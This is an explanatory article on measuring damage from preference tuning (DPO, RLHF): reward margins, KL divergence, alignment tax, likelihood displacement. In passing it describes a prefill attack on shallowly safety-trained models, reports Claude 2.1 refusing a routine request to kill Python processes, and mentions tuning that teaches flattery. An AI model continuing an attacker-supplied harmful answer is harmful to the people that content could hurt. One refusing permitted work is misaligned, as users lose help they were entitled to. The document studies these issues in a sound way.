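# How to tell whether preference tuning has damaged a language model

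## What preference tuning does to a model, and what counts as damage

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model. People, or other models standing in for them, compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Training then adjusts the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. Developers use this method because many qualities of a good answer, such as tact or a sensible length, are easier to recognize than to write down as rules. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits it with much of the success of ChatGPT. But it can also make a model worse at tasks the comparisons didn't cover, such as arithmetic, while the measurements developers watch during training keep improving. Finding that kind of damage takes separate checks.

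### Probabilities, perplexity and KL divergence

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write an answer, the software draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a request $x$ is therefore a product:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

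Here $\pi$ is the model, $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the guide to a software library for preference tuning, uses the example request "The sky is". Suppose a model gives "blue" a probability of 0.6 and "green" 0.4, and gives a full stop a probability of 0.5 after either word. The answer "blue." then has probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

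Real answers can be hundreds of tokens long, which makes their probabilities tiny, so researchers use the natural logarithm of the probability instead. This turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, so the log-probability of "blue." is ln 0.6 + ln 0.5 = −1.20. A value closer to zero means a more likely answer, and a drop of 0.69 means the probability has halved.

Perplexity is the exponential of the negative log-probability per token. For "blue.", the negative log-probability per token is 1.20 / 2 = 0.60, which gives a perplexity of about 1.83. This means the model was, on average, about as unsure at each step as if it had to pick among 1.83 equally likely tokens. Its perplexity on "green." is 2.24. If tuning moves the probability of "blue" to 0.9 and that of "green" to 0.1, perplexity falls to 1.49 on "blue." and rises to 4.47 on "green.", so a perplexity figure means little without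 knowing which text it was measured on.

KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence, in full) compares two models directly. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the tuned model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the starting model, the checkpoint from which preference tuning begins:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

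For the choice between "blue" and "green" this comes to 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. It would be zero if the two models agreed exactly, and it does not measure whether the change was an improvement. Swapping the models gives 0.31, so it is not a true distance, although practitioners often call it "KL distance". The version above averages over what the tuned model would write. As Lambert explains, it grows large when the tuned model puts substantial probability on text that was unlikely under the starting model.

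### From examples to comparisons

After pretraining on large amounts of text, a model only continues documents. Lambert prompts one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then continues with executive orders, gambling law and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through all of its later training, answers in two sentences and stops.

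Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first in that later training. Developers collect good answers to many requests and raise the log-probability the model gives each token in them. This teaches the model to answer requests, but gives it only text to imitate. A preference pair also gives it an answer to avoid. Each pair consists of a request $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (w and l stand for winning and losing). In Hugging Face's toy example, the preferred answer is "blue" and the rejected one is "green". In training logs, the preferred answer is labelled "chosen".

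The older way to use such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It begins with a reward model, a second network that reads a request and an answer and returns a single score $r(x, y)$. Developers fit the scores to the comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance of a preference depend on the difference between two scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

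Equal scores give a 50% chance that a person prefers $y_w$, and a lead of one point gives 73%. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning changes the language model to earn higher scores. Left alone, this process would chase the score into regions where the reward model is unreliable, so the objective includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

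$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is an average over requests and the tuned model's answers, and $\beta$ is a positive number that sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the original model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty also keeps answers varied and stops the model from settling on a few high-scoring ones.

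The objective has an exact solution, which shows what $\beta$ does:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x, y)\Big)$$

$Z(x)$ is a scaling factor that makes the probabilities add up to one. The best possible tuned model is the starting model with each answer reweighted by its reward. The reward is divided by $\beta$, so a larger $\beta$ weakens the reweighting and keeps the tuned model closer to the starting model. In the toy case, the starting model's odds of "blue." over "green." are 3 to 2. If the reward model scores "blue." one point higher, $\beta = 1$ moves the odds to about 4 to 1, while $\beta = 0.1$ moves them to about 33,000 to 1.

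### Direct preference optimization

RLHF requires a separate reward model and a delicate reinforcement learning loop. Rafailov and colleagues found a way around both. They rearranged the solution above to express the reward through the two language models. It equals $\beta$ times the log of how much likelier the best tuned model makes an answer than the starting model does, plus $\beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends on the request alone. It is the same for both answers in a pair, and it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one score from the other. What remains is a loss, a quantity for training to make small, that needs only the pairs and the two models:

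$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \hat r(y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

This is direct preference optimization, or DPO. The average is over the preference pairs in the data. The implicit reward of an answer, $\hat r(y)$, is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of its probability under the tuned model to its probability under the starting model. The reward margin is the implicit reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. In the toy case, with $\beta = 0.1$, the probability of "blue." rose from 0.30 to 0.45, so its implicit reward is 0.04. The probability of "green." fell from 0.20 to 0.05, so its implicit reward is −0.14. The margin is 0.18, and the loss has fallen from 0.69, its value when the two models are identical, to 0.61. The loss depends only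 on the margin, so it can also fall when both answers become less likely.

The derivation of DPO implies that a higher $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference model. Hugging Face's guide can be confusing on this point. Its list of settings, where the default is 0.1, includes the statement "Higher β means less deviation from the reference model", but another passage describes $\beta$ as the strength of the preference signal. In the derivation, $\beta$ multiplies the log-ratios, so when it is large, a small shift in probabilities already produces a wide margin, and further movement reduces the loss only slightly. But the derivation describes an ideal end point. A real run stops after a limited number of steps, and how far the model has moved by then also depends on the learning rate and the data.

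### A working definition of damage

Every successful run changes the model, so not every change is damage. A workable definition of damage is an unintended loss, relative to the starting model, that the preference data did not favor and that users would not accept. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) define forgetting similarly in *CapTrack*, as systematic drift that harms a model's capabilities, its default behavior or its reliability in carrying out instructions. They add that some changes are trade-offs that depend on the application.

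Their breadth is justified by one of their examples, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model after further training on legal data. Its score rose by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a hard exam of general knowledge, and by 0.7% on a test of instruction-following, but its robustness across languages fell by 16.4%. Someone who ran only the two familiar tests would have missed this loss. Measuring only the targeted value can also miss losses in other values. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) reports that, in experiments on four models, interventions with similar gains on the value they targeted could shift other values in markedly different ways.

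Preference data can teach things its builders did not intend. If the people comparing answers lean toward supportive ones, the pairs will teach flattery, and a model that flatters has learned exactly what was in them. It therefore seems better to read "did not ask for" as referring to what the builders meant to teach. Flattery then counts as damage even when the training worked perfectly.

### Four ways a run can turn out

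A model can learn the preferences and still lose other abilities, so the two need separate measures. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) measure both relative to the starting model. Alignment gain is the rise in the share of unseen pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer the higher probability. Forgetting is the fall in the average score on general tests. They sorted preference pairs by how strongly the starting model already leaned toward one answer, and trained on each group separately. The group with the weakest leanings produced a gain of 3.33 points with almost no forgetting (0.08). Another group produced the same gain but forgetting of 0.84, a difference that measuring alignment gain alone would have missed.

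Preference tuning can make a model worse at some tasks, a loss researchers call an alignment tax. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) used a variant of DPO to tune a 4-billion-parameter model on 549 preference pairs about company filings, and repeated the run with eight random seeds. Most of the pairs favored long analytical prose. Accuracy fell by 0.55 points at extracting three fields from a passage, by 3.52 points at writing structured commands for a search tool, and by 30 points on a task that required a bare label from a list of five. The study used one small model and synthetic preferences, so the sizes of these drops may not carry over to other models, but it shows that the same tuning run can do almost no harm on one task and severe harm on another.

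A model may also learn the preferences only superficially. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that supervised fine-tuning and DPO mainly alter the first few tokens of an answer and leave later ones close to what the starting model would produce. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) describes the same pattern in safety training. Such a model begins its answer to a dangerous request with a refusal, but if an attacker supplies the first words of a compliant answer, it may continue from them.

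It is unclear how general this is. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds the evidence compatible with shallow change in selected models and settings, but not enough to establish that such training affects only style. Lambert rejects the stronger idea that all training after pretraining is superficial, citing models that improved on a wide range of reasoning tests after reinforcement learning on mathematics. But that training used problems with checkable answers, so it is weak evidence about training on comparisons. Surface learning is not strictly damage, since the starting model lacked the deeper behavior too, but it matters here because a model that has learned only the surface will pass a test for lost abilities.

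A broken model is usually easier to spot. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden switches of language, floods of special characters, and mathematical reasoning that is possible to follow but reaches a wildly wrong answer. Rafailov and colleagues give an example from a cruder method they used for comparison, which simply raised the probability of preferred answers and lowered that of rejected ones. Asked to summarize a forum post, the model wrote "girl" and then "when" over and over. They suggest that DPO avoids this because it gives each pair less weight once the model ranks it correctly. Lambert also says that scores on knowledge benchmarks, which hardly change in ordinary tuning, can drop by 10 to 20 points when something in the set-up is badly wrong. Repeated runs of one such benchmark, MMLU, on the same model typically differ by about 0.2 points.

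### When a changed number is a fault

The same change in a measurement can mean that preference tuning worked or that it failed. Lambert, for example, says Meta's Llama 3 chat models are popular partly because they are more succinct than their rivals, and a developer who wanted succinct answers would welcome a drop in average length. In Yuan's data, by contrast, the short answers were long ones with the figures, dates and section references removed. A model that shortened its answers this way would leave out details that readers of company filings need.

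Tuning can reduce a model's wrong answers while also reducing its right ones. Suppose a model answers 100 questions before tuning, 60 correctly and 40 wrongly. After tuning, it gets 58 right and 12 wrong, and says it doesn't know the other 30. Most users would accept 2 fewer right answers in exchange for 28 fewer wrong ones. If it had instead got 30 right and 12 wrong and declined 58, it would have made the same number of errors but lost half of its original correct answers.

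A count of refusals also doesn't separate appropriate refusals from mistaken ones. Rafailov and colleagues print a sample in which their DPO model refuses, on privacy grounds, to give the home address of a named heir to a hotel fortune. Claude 2.1, a 2023 model from Anthropic, refused to tell a user how to kill all the Python processes on a server, which is a routine way of stopping programs. Lambert cautions that failures like the Claude one do not come from training alone, because the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation also contribute. A fair comparison therefore runs the starting and tuned models under the same instructions.

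A drop in measured accuracy is sometimes a scoring error. Partway through Yuan's runs, measured accuracy on the extraction task fell to about 62% because the model had begun to write "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". Accuracy was about 99% with a scorer that accepted both forms.

Reading the answers would settle many of these cases, but it is slow, so it makes sense to do the checks in order of effort. Training logs already exist when training ends, and running the model over fixed text takes little compute. Tests on generated answers take more work, and human judgment takes the most.

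## What the reward margin shows and what it hides

A DPO run produces evidence about damage before anyone tests the finished model. Every few steps, the training software records the loss, the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected answers, and the margin between them. A rising margin only shows that the gap between the two answers has widened since the start. That can happen in a healthy model or a broken one, so a developer can't conclude from the margin alone that training is going well.

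### How the logged numbers follow from the loss

An answer's implicit reward is β times the change in its log-probability since the start of training, and the margin is the preferred reward minus the rejected one. With $m$ for the margin, the loss on one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m) = \log\big(1 + e^{-m}\big)$$

Hugging Face's library averages each quantity over the pairs and logs the results as `rewards/chosen`, `rewards/rejected`, `rewards/margins` and `loss`. It also logs `rewards/accuracies`, the share of pairs with a margin above zero. `logps/chosen` and `logps/rejected` are the log-probabilities under the tuned model, without the reference model's log-probabilities subtracted.

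The units confuse newcomers. In a forum thread, *DPO - Metric Interpretation*, a user reported a preferred reward that rose to 15 and a rejected reward that fell to −35, and asked what the numbers meant, since they were not probabilities. If that run used the library's default β of 0.1, the average log-probability of the preferred answers had risen by 150 and that of the rejected answers had fallen by 350. A log-probability cannot exceed zero, so the preferred answers must have started at −150 or lower on average, which suggests they were long.

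The loss also determines how hard training pushes on each pair:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} = +\beta\,\sigma(-m)$$

The loss pushes the preferred answer up as strongly as it pushes the rejected one down. Both pushes are scaled by $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin. This factor is 0.5 at a margin of zero, 0.18 at 1.5 and 0.007 at 5, so a pair the model already separates well has little further influence. Because the loss depends only on the margin, it does not control how probable either answer becomes.

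### Three models with the same margin

This example uses β = 0.1 and a pair of answers that both start with a log-probability of −100. Here are three ways the run might end.

| | Final log-probabilities (preferred, rejected) | Preferred reward | Rejected reward | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | −95, −110 | +0.5 | −1.0 | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| Run B | −130, −145 | −3.0 | −4.5 | 1.5 | 0.20 |
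| Run C | −85, −100 | +1.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.20 |

Run A made the preferred answer about 150 times more likely and the rejected answer about 22,000 times less likely, which is roughly what most people think DPO does. Run C made the preferred answer over three million times more likely and left the probability of the rejected answer unchanged.

In run B the preferred answer is about ten trillion times less likely than under the starting model. If the answer is 50 tokens long, its perplexity has risen from 7.4 to 13.5. Probabilities must add up to one, so this model has moved probability to answers outside the pair, and the log contains no information about what those answers are. They might be better than either answer in the pair, or they might be gibberish. (Such a fall can occur when the training updates for the two answers largely overlap.)

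Real runs do differ in this way. Hugging Face's guide notes that DPO typically widens the margin by making rejected answers less likely, and in Yuan's runs the margin reached about 7 almost entirely because the rejected reward fell. Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, gives a case where the difference mattered. Tang tuned a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on 161 preference pairs taken from its own attempts at simulated customer service, then ran it on 375 tasks. Of 16 configurations, Tang prints the training figures for three:

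| Outcome on the tasks | Preferred reward | Margin | Accuracy in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved, and chosen for use | +0.03 | 2.83 | 93% |
| Overfit; banking score collapsed to 0.01 | −0.28 | 3.93 | 91% |
| Severe forgetting in airline and retail tasks | −1.16 | 5.05 | 94% |

Anyone choosing by margin or by accuracy would have picked the worst of the three models. The sign of the preferred reward separated the good model from the two bad ones, and Tang reports that it was the most useful signal across all 16 configurations. This is still weak evidence for a general rule, because it comes from one model and one set of tasks, without error bars. Even the chosen model raised the average score only from 0.338 to 0.355.

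### Why margins from different runs rarely compare

A margin can be large just because training went on longer. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so on cleanly labelled pairs DPO keeps widening the gap. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026) derive in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* that the margin then grows roughly with the logarithm of training time. They compared DPO with IPO, a variant whose loss penalizes the squared distance from a fixed target margin. After 2,000 steps on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, DPO's margin had reached 1,540, while IPO's stayed near its target of 5. (They define the margin without the factor β, so these figures are not on the same scale as those in the table of runs A to C.) Yet when they tuned three models with each method, DPO and IPO scored within two points of each other on tests of instruction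 following.

Mislabelled pairs lower the margin. When Xu and colleagues swapped the labels on 5% of pairs, DPO's final margin dropped from 1,041 to 114, and with 20% swapped it was 64. A very wide margin produces a large loss on a pair whose label is wrong, so when the data contains such pairs, the loss has a minimum at a finite margin. A low margin may therefore reflect noisy data. When they varied label smoothing, a setting that builds a small chance of label error into the loss, the final margin ranged from 1,605 down to 341, while accuracy on their downstream test stayed between 49% and 52%. On a set of hard competition mathematics problems, margin and accuracy were only weakly correlated, at about 0.13.

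The choice of preference pairs has a similar effect. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, tuned the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on several datasets with β fixed at 0.3. Training for harmlessness gave a margin of 0.9 on one dataset and 14.1 on another. Within a single dataset, training for verbosity gave 4.0 and training for coherence gave 0.9, probably because differences in length are easier to detect than differences in coherence, not because the model learned verbosity four times as well.

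Bhandari and colleagues also found that the margin and the accuracy moved in opposite directions when they trained a model for helpfulness and then for harmlessness. On the helpfulness pairs, the average margin rose from 0.62 to 1.23 during the second stage, but accuracy fell from 67.3% to 57.4%. This can happen when a minority of pairs gain a lot. Two pairs with margins of +5 and −2 average 1.5, the same as in the table of runs A to C, but their average loss is 1.07, compared with 0.20 if both margins were 1.5. A logged loss well above $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the average margin, is a sign that the margins vary widely between pairs.

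Length distorts the margin because a log-probability is a sum over tokens. *ξ-DPO* (2026) explains that longer answers produce larger values, which is why the SimPO variant divides by the number of tokens. Because of this distortion, the margin can rise even as the model gets worse. Suppose a model gets slightly worse at predicting all text, so that every token loses 0.1 of log-probability. A preferred answer of 100 tokens falls by 10 and a rejected answer of 300 tokens falls by 30. With β = 0.1 the margin is then +2.0, although the model has learned nothing about which answer is better. Dividing each sum by its length gives a margin of zero. Dividing by length also changes the scale, so a margin of 7 from a length-normalized run like Yuan's isn't directly comparable to a margin of 7 in ordinary DPO.

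The value of β also changes the margin's scale. A margin of 1.5 corresponds to a log-probability gap of 15 when β is 0.1 and to one of 150 when β is 0.01. Dividing each run's margin by its β puts the runs on the same scale, but the result still doesn't measure quality.

Numerical precision usually matters less. Two programs can round the same log-probabilities differently. *Relax* (2026) measured this in a reinforcement learning run, where one program trained the model and another generated its answers. The log-probabilities from the two differed by 0.0122 in the BF16 number format and by 0.0016 in FP16, which keeps more digits. If an error of 0.0122 on each of 500 tokens always had the same sign, the total would be about 6, or 0.6 on the reward scale at β = 0.1. Random errors would mostly cancel, leaving about 0.03 on that scale. The risk is greatest when a developer computes the starting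 model's log-probabilities separately, in another format. Scoring both models in the same format avoids this risk, and Yuan also repeated the calculation with 4-bit and 16-bit weights.

### Accuracy in the log and accuracy in the model

The accuracy in a DPO log is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer has become more likely relative to the rejected one since training began. It is easy to misread as ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the tuned model gives the preferred answer the higher probability. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two.

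Suppose the preferred answer starts at −120 and the rejected one at −100, and training moves them to −112 and −107. With β = 0.1 the margin is 1.5, and the log counts the pair as correct. But the model still finds the rejected answer about 150 times likelier. Chen and colleagues prove how low the loss must go before the ranking changes. If the rejected answer starts ahead by $c$ in log-probability, the tuned model ranks the pair correctly only once

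$$\mathcal{L} \le -\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

In this example $c$ is 20, so the loss on the pair must fall to 0.13, and a loss of 0.20 is not enough. For a lead of 100, it would have to fall below 0.00005. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) also concludes, by a different argument, that when the starting model disfavors the preferred answer, a model can achieve a low loss while still preferring the rejected one.

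In practice, few rankings changed when Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on a dataset of human comparisons from Anthropic. When Pythia's loss on unseen pairs was at its lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the starting model ranked wrongly. They also tested four publicly available preference-tuned models, which ranked between 40% and 42% of pairs correctly on one dataset, where a perfectly trained model would typically have ranked at least 93% correctly. Part of the shortfall comes from length, since preferred answers tend to be longer and longer answers have lower probabilities. Dividing by length raised the four models' accuracy to 53% or 54%.

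Low ranking accuracy doesn't necessarily make a model bad, because users see the answers it writes, not how it would rank two given answers. Chen and colleagues therefore compared ranking accuracy with win rate, using GPT-4 to judge 500 answers from Pythia 2.8B at different points in training. At first the two rose together. As the model's weights moved further from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell. The loss on unseen pairs was still improving at that point, so the usual check for overfitting would have missed the decline. The result shows that the two measures can move in opposite directions, but it is an older result from a small model trained on a single dataset, and GPT-4 has biases as a judge, for instance toward longer answers.

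### Why a lower loss need not produce better answers

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, give two mathematical reasons why the loss can fall while the model gets worse. One is that the loss covers only the answers in the dataset. For example, suppose a request has three possible answers, and people always prefer A to B and either of those to C, but the dataset only has comparisons between A and B. The starting model gives A, B and C with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, and tuning changes these to 20%, 2% and 78%. A was as likely as B and is now ten times as likely, so at β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.58. But the model now gives the worst answer most of the time, and its win rate against the starting model is about 25%, where 50% would mean no change.

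Collecting new comparisons throughout training, on answers from the current model, would close that gap in coverage. But Zhang and Ranganath prove that a model with a higher loss could still have a higher win rate, because the loss measures how well the implicit rewards predict people's choices. Suppose two answers start out equally likely, people choose the first in 60% of comparisons, and β is 1. The loss is lowest, at 0.67, when the model gives the first answer 60% of the time. A model that gave it 90% of the time would have a loss of 0.98, because its implicit rewards would predict that people choose that answer in 90% of comparisons. Yet its win rate against the starting model would be higher, at 54% instead of 51%.

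They conclude that developers using DPO should choose among checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) by win rate or some other measure instead of by loss. They do not extend this to methods that optimize win rate directly, which they say include RLHF. In their experiments with such methods, lower training loss tended to go with a higher win rate. They also argue that win rate is the only evaluation that follows from preference data alone. That may well be right, but a win rate on chat requests would not reveal that a model had become worse at arithmetic.

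### Pollanen's sweep of β

The studies so far compare the margin with win rates or scores on particular tasks. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, claims that a higher margin can go with worse reasoning. According to Pollanen, the standard practice is to train with several values of β and deploy the model with the best margin. To test this practice, Pollanen tuned three 7-billion-parameter models (Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen-1.5) at 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1. Each run started from a fresh copy of the model and lasted 200 steps.

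Pollanen then gave each tuned model 14 short test items, or probes: three on logic, three on arithmetic, four on output format, two on resisting false claims and two on negated questions. The score on a probe is the average log-probability per token of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one, so a positive score means the model assigns the correct answer a higher average.

In LLaMA-2, higher margins went with lower logic scores, with a correlation of −0.91 across the 13 runs. In Mistral, the correlation was +0.27 for logic but −0.70 for format and −0.64 for negation. Mistral's average logic score was positive only at β values of 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012, and negative at all the others. Near those three values, changing the random seed could reverse the sign. The highest margin, 8.3, came at β = 0.1, where the logic score was −0.38. Qwen changed smoothly.

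Pollanen also tested whether damage persists after β is lowered. One group of models trained at β = 0.01 for 200 steps. Another trained at β = 0.02 for 200 steps and then at 0.01 for 200 more. Over five seeds, the first group averaged +0.29 on logic and −0.76 on format, while the second averaged −0.12 on logic and −1.02 on format. Both differences were statistically significant in a paired t-test, but a second test that makes fewer assumptions gave p = 0.06 for logic. Pollanen concludes that training at a high β causes losses that lowering it does not undo.

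The models that began at the higher β also trained for twice as many steps, which alone could explain the difference. A fair comparison would need a group trained for 400 steps at a β of 0.01 throughout.

Three logic probes are also very few. At β = 0.01, Mistral's scores on them were −0.62, +2.38 and −1.62, which average to just above zero. Pollanen reports that the score on one probe was positive at every β, one was never positive, and one was positive only at β = 0.001. At that setting the model got two of the three right, yet its average score was the lowest of the sweep. The sudden improvement in the supposedly good range is therefore a change in the size of the scores, and the model still favored the correct answer only on the probe it got right at every β.

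The LLaMA-2 correlation has a related weakness. Pollanen describes that model's logic score as flat and "frozen", and it stayed negative in further runs at three learning rates. The correlation of −0.91 shows that the score tended to fall as the margin rose, but not how far it fell. The model was failing the logic probes throughout, so it had little logical ability to lose. The Mistral table also has no row for the untuned model, so it can't show how much ability tuning removed.

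Pollanen treats a larger β as more "pressure" to fit the preferences, whereas in the usual reading, which Chen and colleagues share, a larger β holds the model closer to where it started. The margins can help decide between the two. If Pollanen's software multiplies the logged margin by β, as Hugging Face's does, then dividing by β gives the change in log-probabilities. For Mistral, this is about 2,800 at β = 0.0005 and 83 at β = 0.1. On that assumption, the models with the smallest β moved furthest, as expected under the usual reading.

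The same division reorders the models, so that the one with the highest logged margin has the smallest change in log-probabilities. It also changes Mistral's correlation between margin and logic from the published +0.27 to about −0.61. Its effect on LLaMA-2's correlation of −0.91 is unknown. Because the sign of the correlation can depend on the choice of units, it is a poor basis for a claim about reasoning.

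Pollanen also cites as evidence that Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, peaked at β = 0.02 while its logic scores were "strongly negative". But the table gives the logic score at that setting as −0.02, which is close to neutral. The advice to avoid choosing β by the logged margin is still sound, because the change of scale is enough to justify it.

### What a margin curve can be used for

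The margin is most useful for catching faults in the run itself. Before the first update, the tuned and starting models are identical, so every reward and every margin should be zero and the loss should be 0.69. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) notes that this holds for every pair, however much its answers differ in quality. A run that begins with a clearly nonzero margin was probably set up wrongly, for example with the wrong checkpoint loaded as the starting model.

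If a run isn't learning, the margin is still near zero after a few hundred steps, the loss is still about 0.69 and accuracy is close to 50%. The learning rate may be too low, or the software may have cut off long answers before the point where the preferred and rejected versions differ. But a rising margin does not prove that the labels are right. If someone swapped the preferred and rejected columns throughout the dataset, the training curve would look just as good. A small set of hand-checked pairs kept out of training would reveal the mistake, because the margin on those pairs would fall below zero.

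Sudden large swings in the margin, especially with a jump in update size, suggest that a run has become unstable. If the margin keeps widening on the training pairs while the loss on unseen pairs gets worse, the model is probably memorizing. In the Pythia experiment, the win rate fell while the loss on unseen pairs was still improving, so this warning may come late.

It is reasonable to compare margins between runs that share the same starting model, data, β, loss and treatment of length. If four seeds of one configuration end with margins near 3 and a fifth ends at 9, the fifth is worth investigating. It also helps to plot the preferred and rejected rewards, which the software already logs, as separate lines. For run B in the table, the preferred line would end at −3.0, a fall that a plot of the margin alone would not show.

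## When the preferred answers become less likely

In run B of the earlier example, the margin rose while the preferred answer became about ten trillion times less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term likelihood displacement for a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred answers while training lowers the preference loss. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a run that trained a small model, GPT-2 Medium, on 100 pairs. Between the first epoch (a full pass over the data) and the thousandth, the average log-probability fell from −247.2 to −308.3 for preferred answers and from −258.9 to −436.9 for rejected ones, so the gap grew from 11.7 to 128.6. Few developers train for a thousand epochs, but much shorter runs show the same pattern. *ACPO* (2026) also reports it in models that work with both images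 and text.

Whether displacement damages a model depends on which answers become more likely. Most requests have many good answers, and moving probability from one good answer to another doesn't make the model worse.

### Why both answers can fall together

DPO pushes the two answers apart with equal force, but training can't adjust their log-probabilities separately. It changes the model's weights, the numbers behind every prediction, and a change made for one answer also affects the other. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this gradient entanglement. Let $g_w$ be the gradient of the preferred answer's log-probability, meaning the list of how fast it changes as each weight changes, and let $g_l$ be the same for the rejected answer. A small training step then has roughly these effects:

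$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx C\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

$C$ is a positive number that depends on the learning rate, β and the current margin. The squared length $\|g_w\|^2$ measures how much a step made for the preferred answer raises that answer. The inner product $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ measures how much the same step also raises the rejected answer. With invented numbers and $C = 1$, three outcomes are possible:

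| $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$ | $\lVert g_l\rVert^2$ | $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ | Preferred | Rejected | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 1 | +3 | −8 | +11 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |

The loss improves whenever the gap in likelihood between the preferred and rejected answers widens, even if both become more likely or both become less likely. Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected answer often has the larger gradient, which makes a joint fall more common than a joint rise. They did see both rise in a run on Mistral 7B, which can also be a problem because the model becomes more likely to give the rejected answer.

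Answers share gradients when they share words. To show this, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. In one dataset, the two answers were the single words "Positive" and "Negative". In the others, the same suffix followed both words, as in "Positive sentiment based on my judgement." The preferred answer became more likely in the single-word dataset but less likely in those with a suffix, and it fell further with the longer suffix.

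Their analysis of a simplified model explains why. The loss raises the probability of "sentiment" after "Positive" and lowers it after "Negative", but the two contexts are so alike that each push also affects the other prediction. They assume that the model is less sure of the shared words in the rejected answer, which makes the downward push stronger. The word that differs therefore becomes more likely in the preferred answer, while each shared word after it becomes less likely. With a long enough suffix, the decreases outweigh the increase. The formulas above are only approximate, though. In the suffix experiments, the measured gradients implied that the preferred answer's probability should rise, but it fell.

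### The squeezing effect

If the preferred and rejected answers both lose probability, other answers must gain it. Ren and Sutherland (2024) argue in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that much of it goes to whatever the model was already most likely to produce. They call this the squeezing effect.

Preferred answers can become less likely because of how a model computes probabilities. The model gives each possible next token a score, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A training step that pushes one token down lowers its score and raises every other token's score in proportion to that token's current probability. Suppose four words could come next, with probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and training pushes down the last. After one large step, the probabilities are 80%, 14%, 5.6% and 0.2%. Because the rejected word had only one percentage point to lose,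 nearly all of the most likely word's ten-point gain came from the two other words, which the data had not rejected.

If the preferred answer contains the 9% word, it has lost more than a third of its probability. DPO also pushes the preferred word up, and if both pushes acted on this one prediction, the preferred word would still gain probability overall. But after the first word on which two answers differ, the pushes act on different predictions, so the upward push may not make up for the loss. The effect is worst when the rejected answer was already unlikely, which is common when people or another model wrote the pairs.

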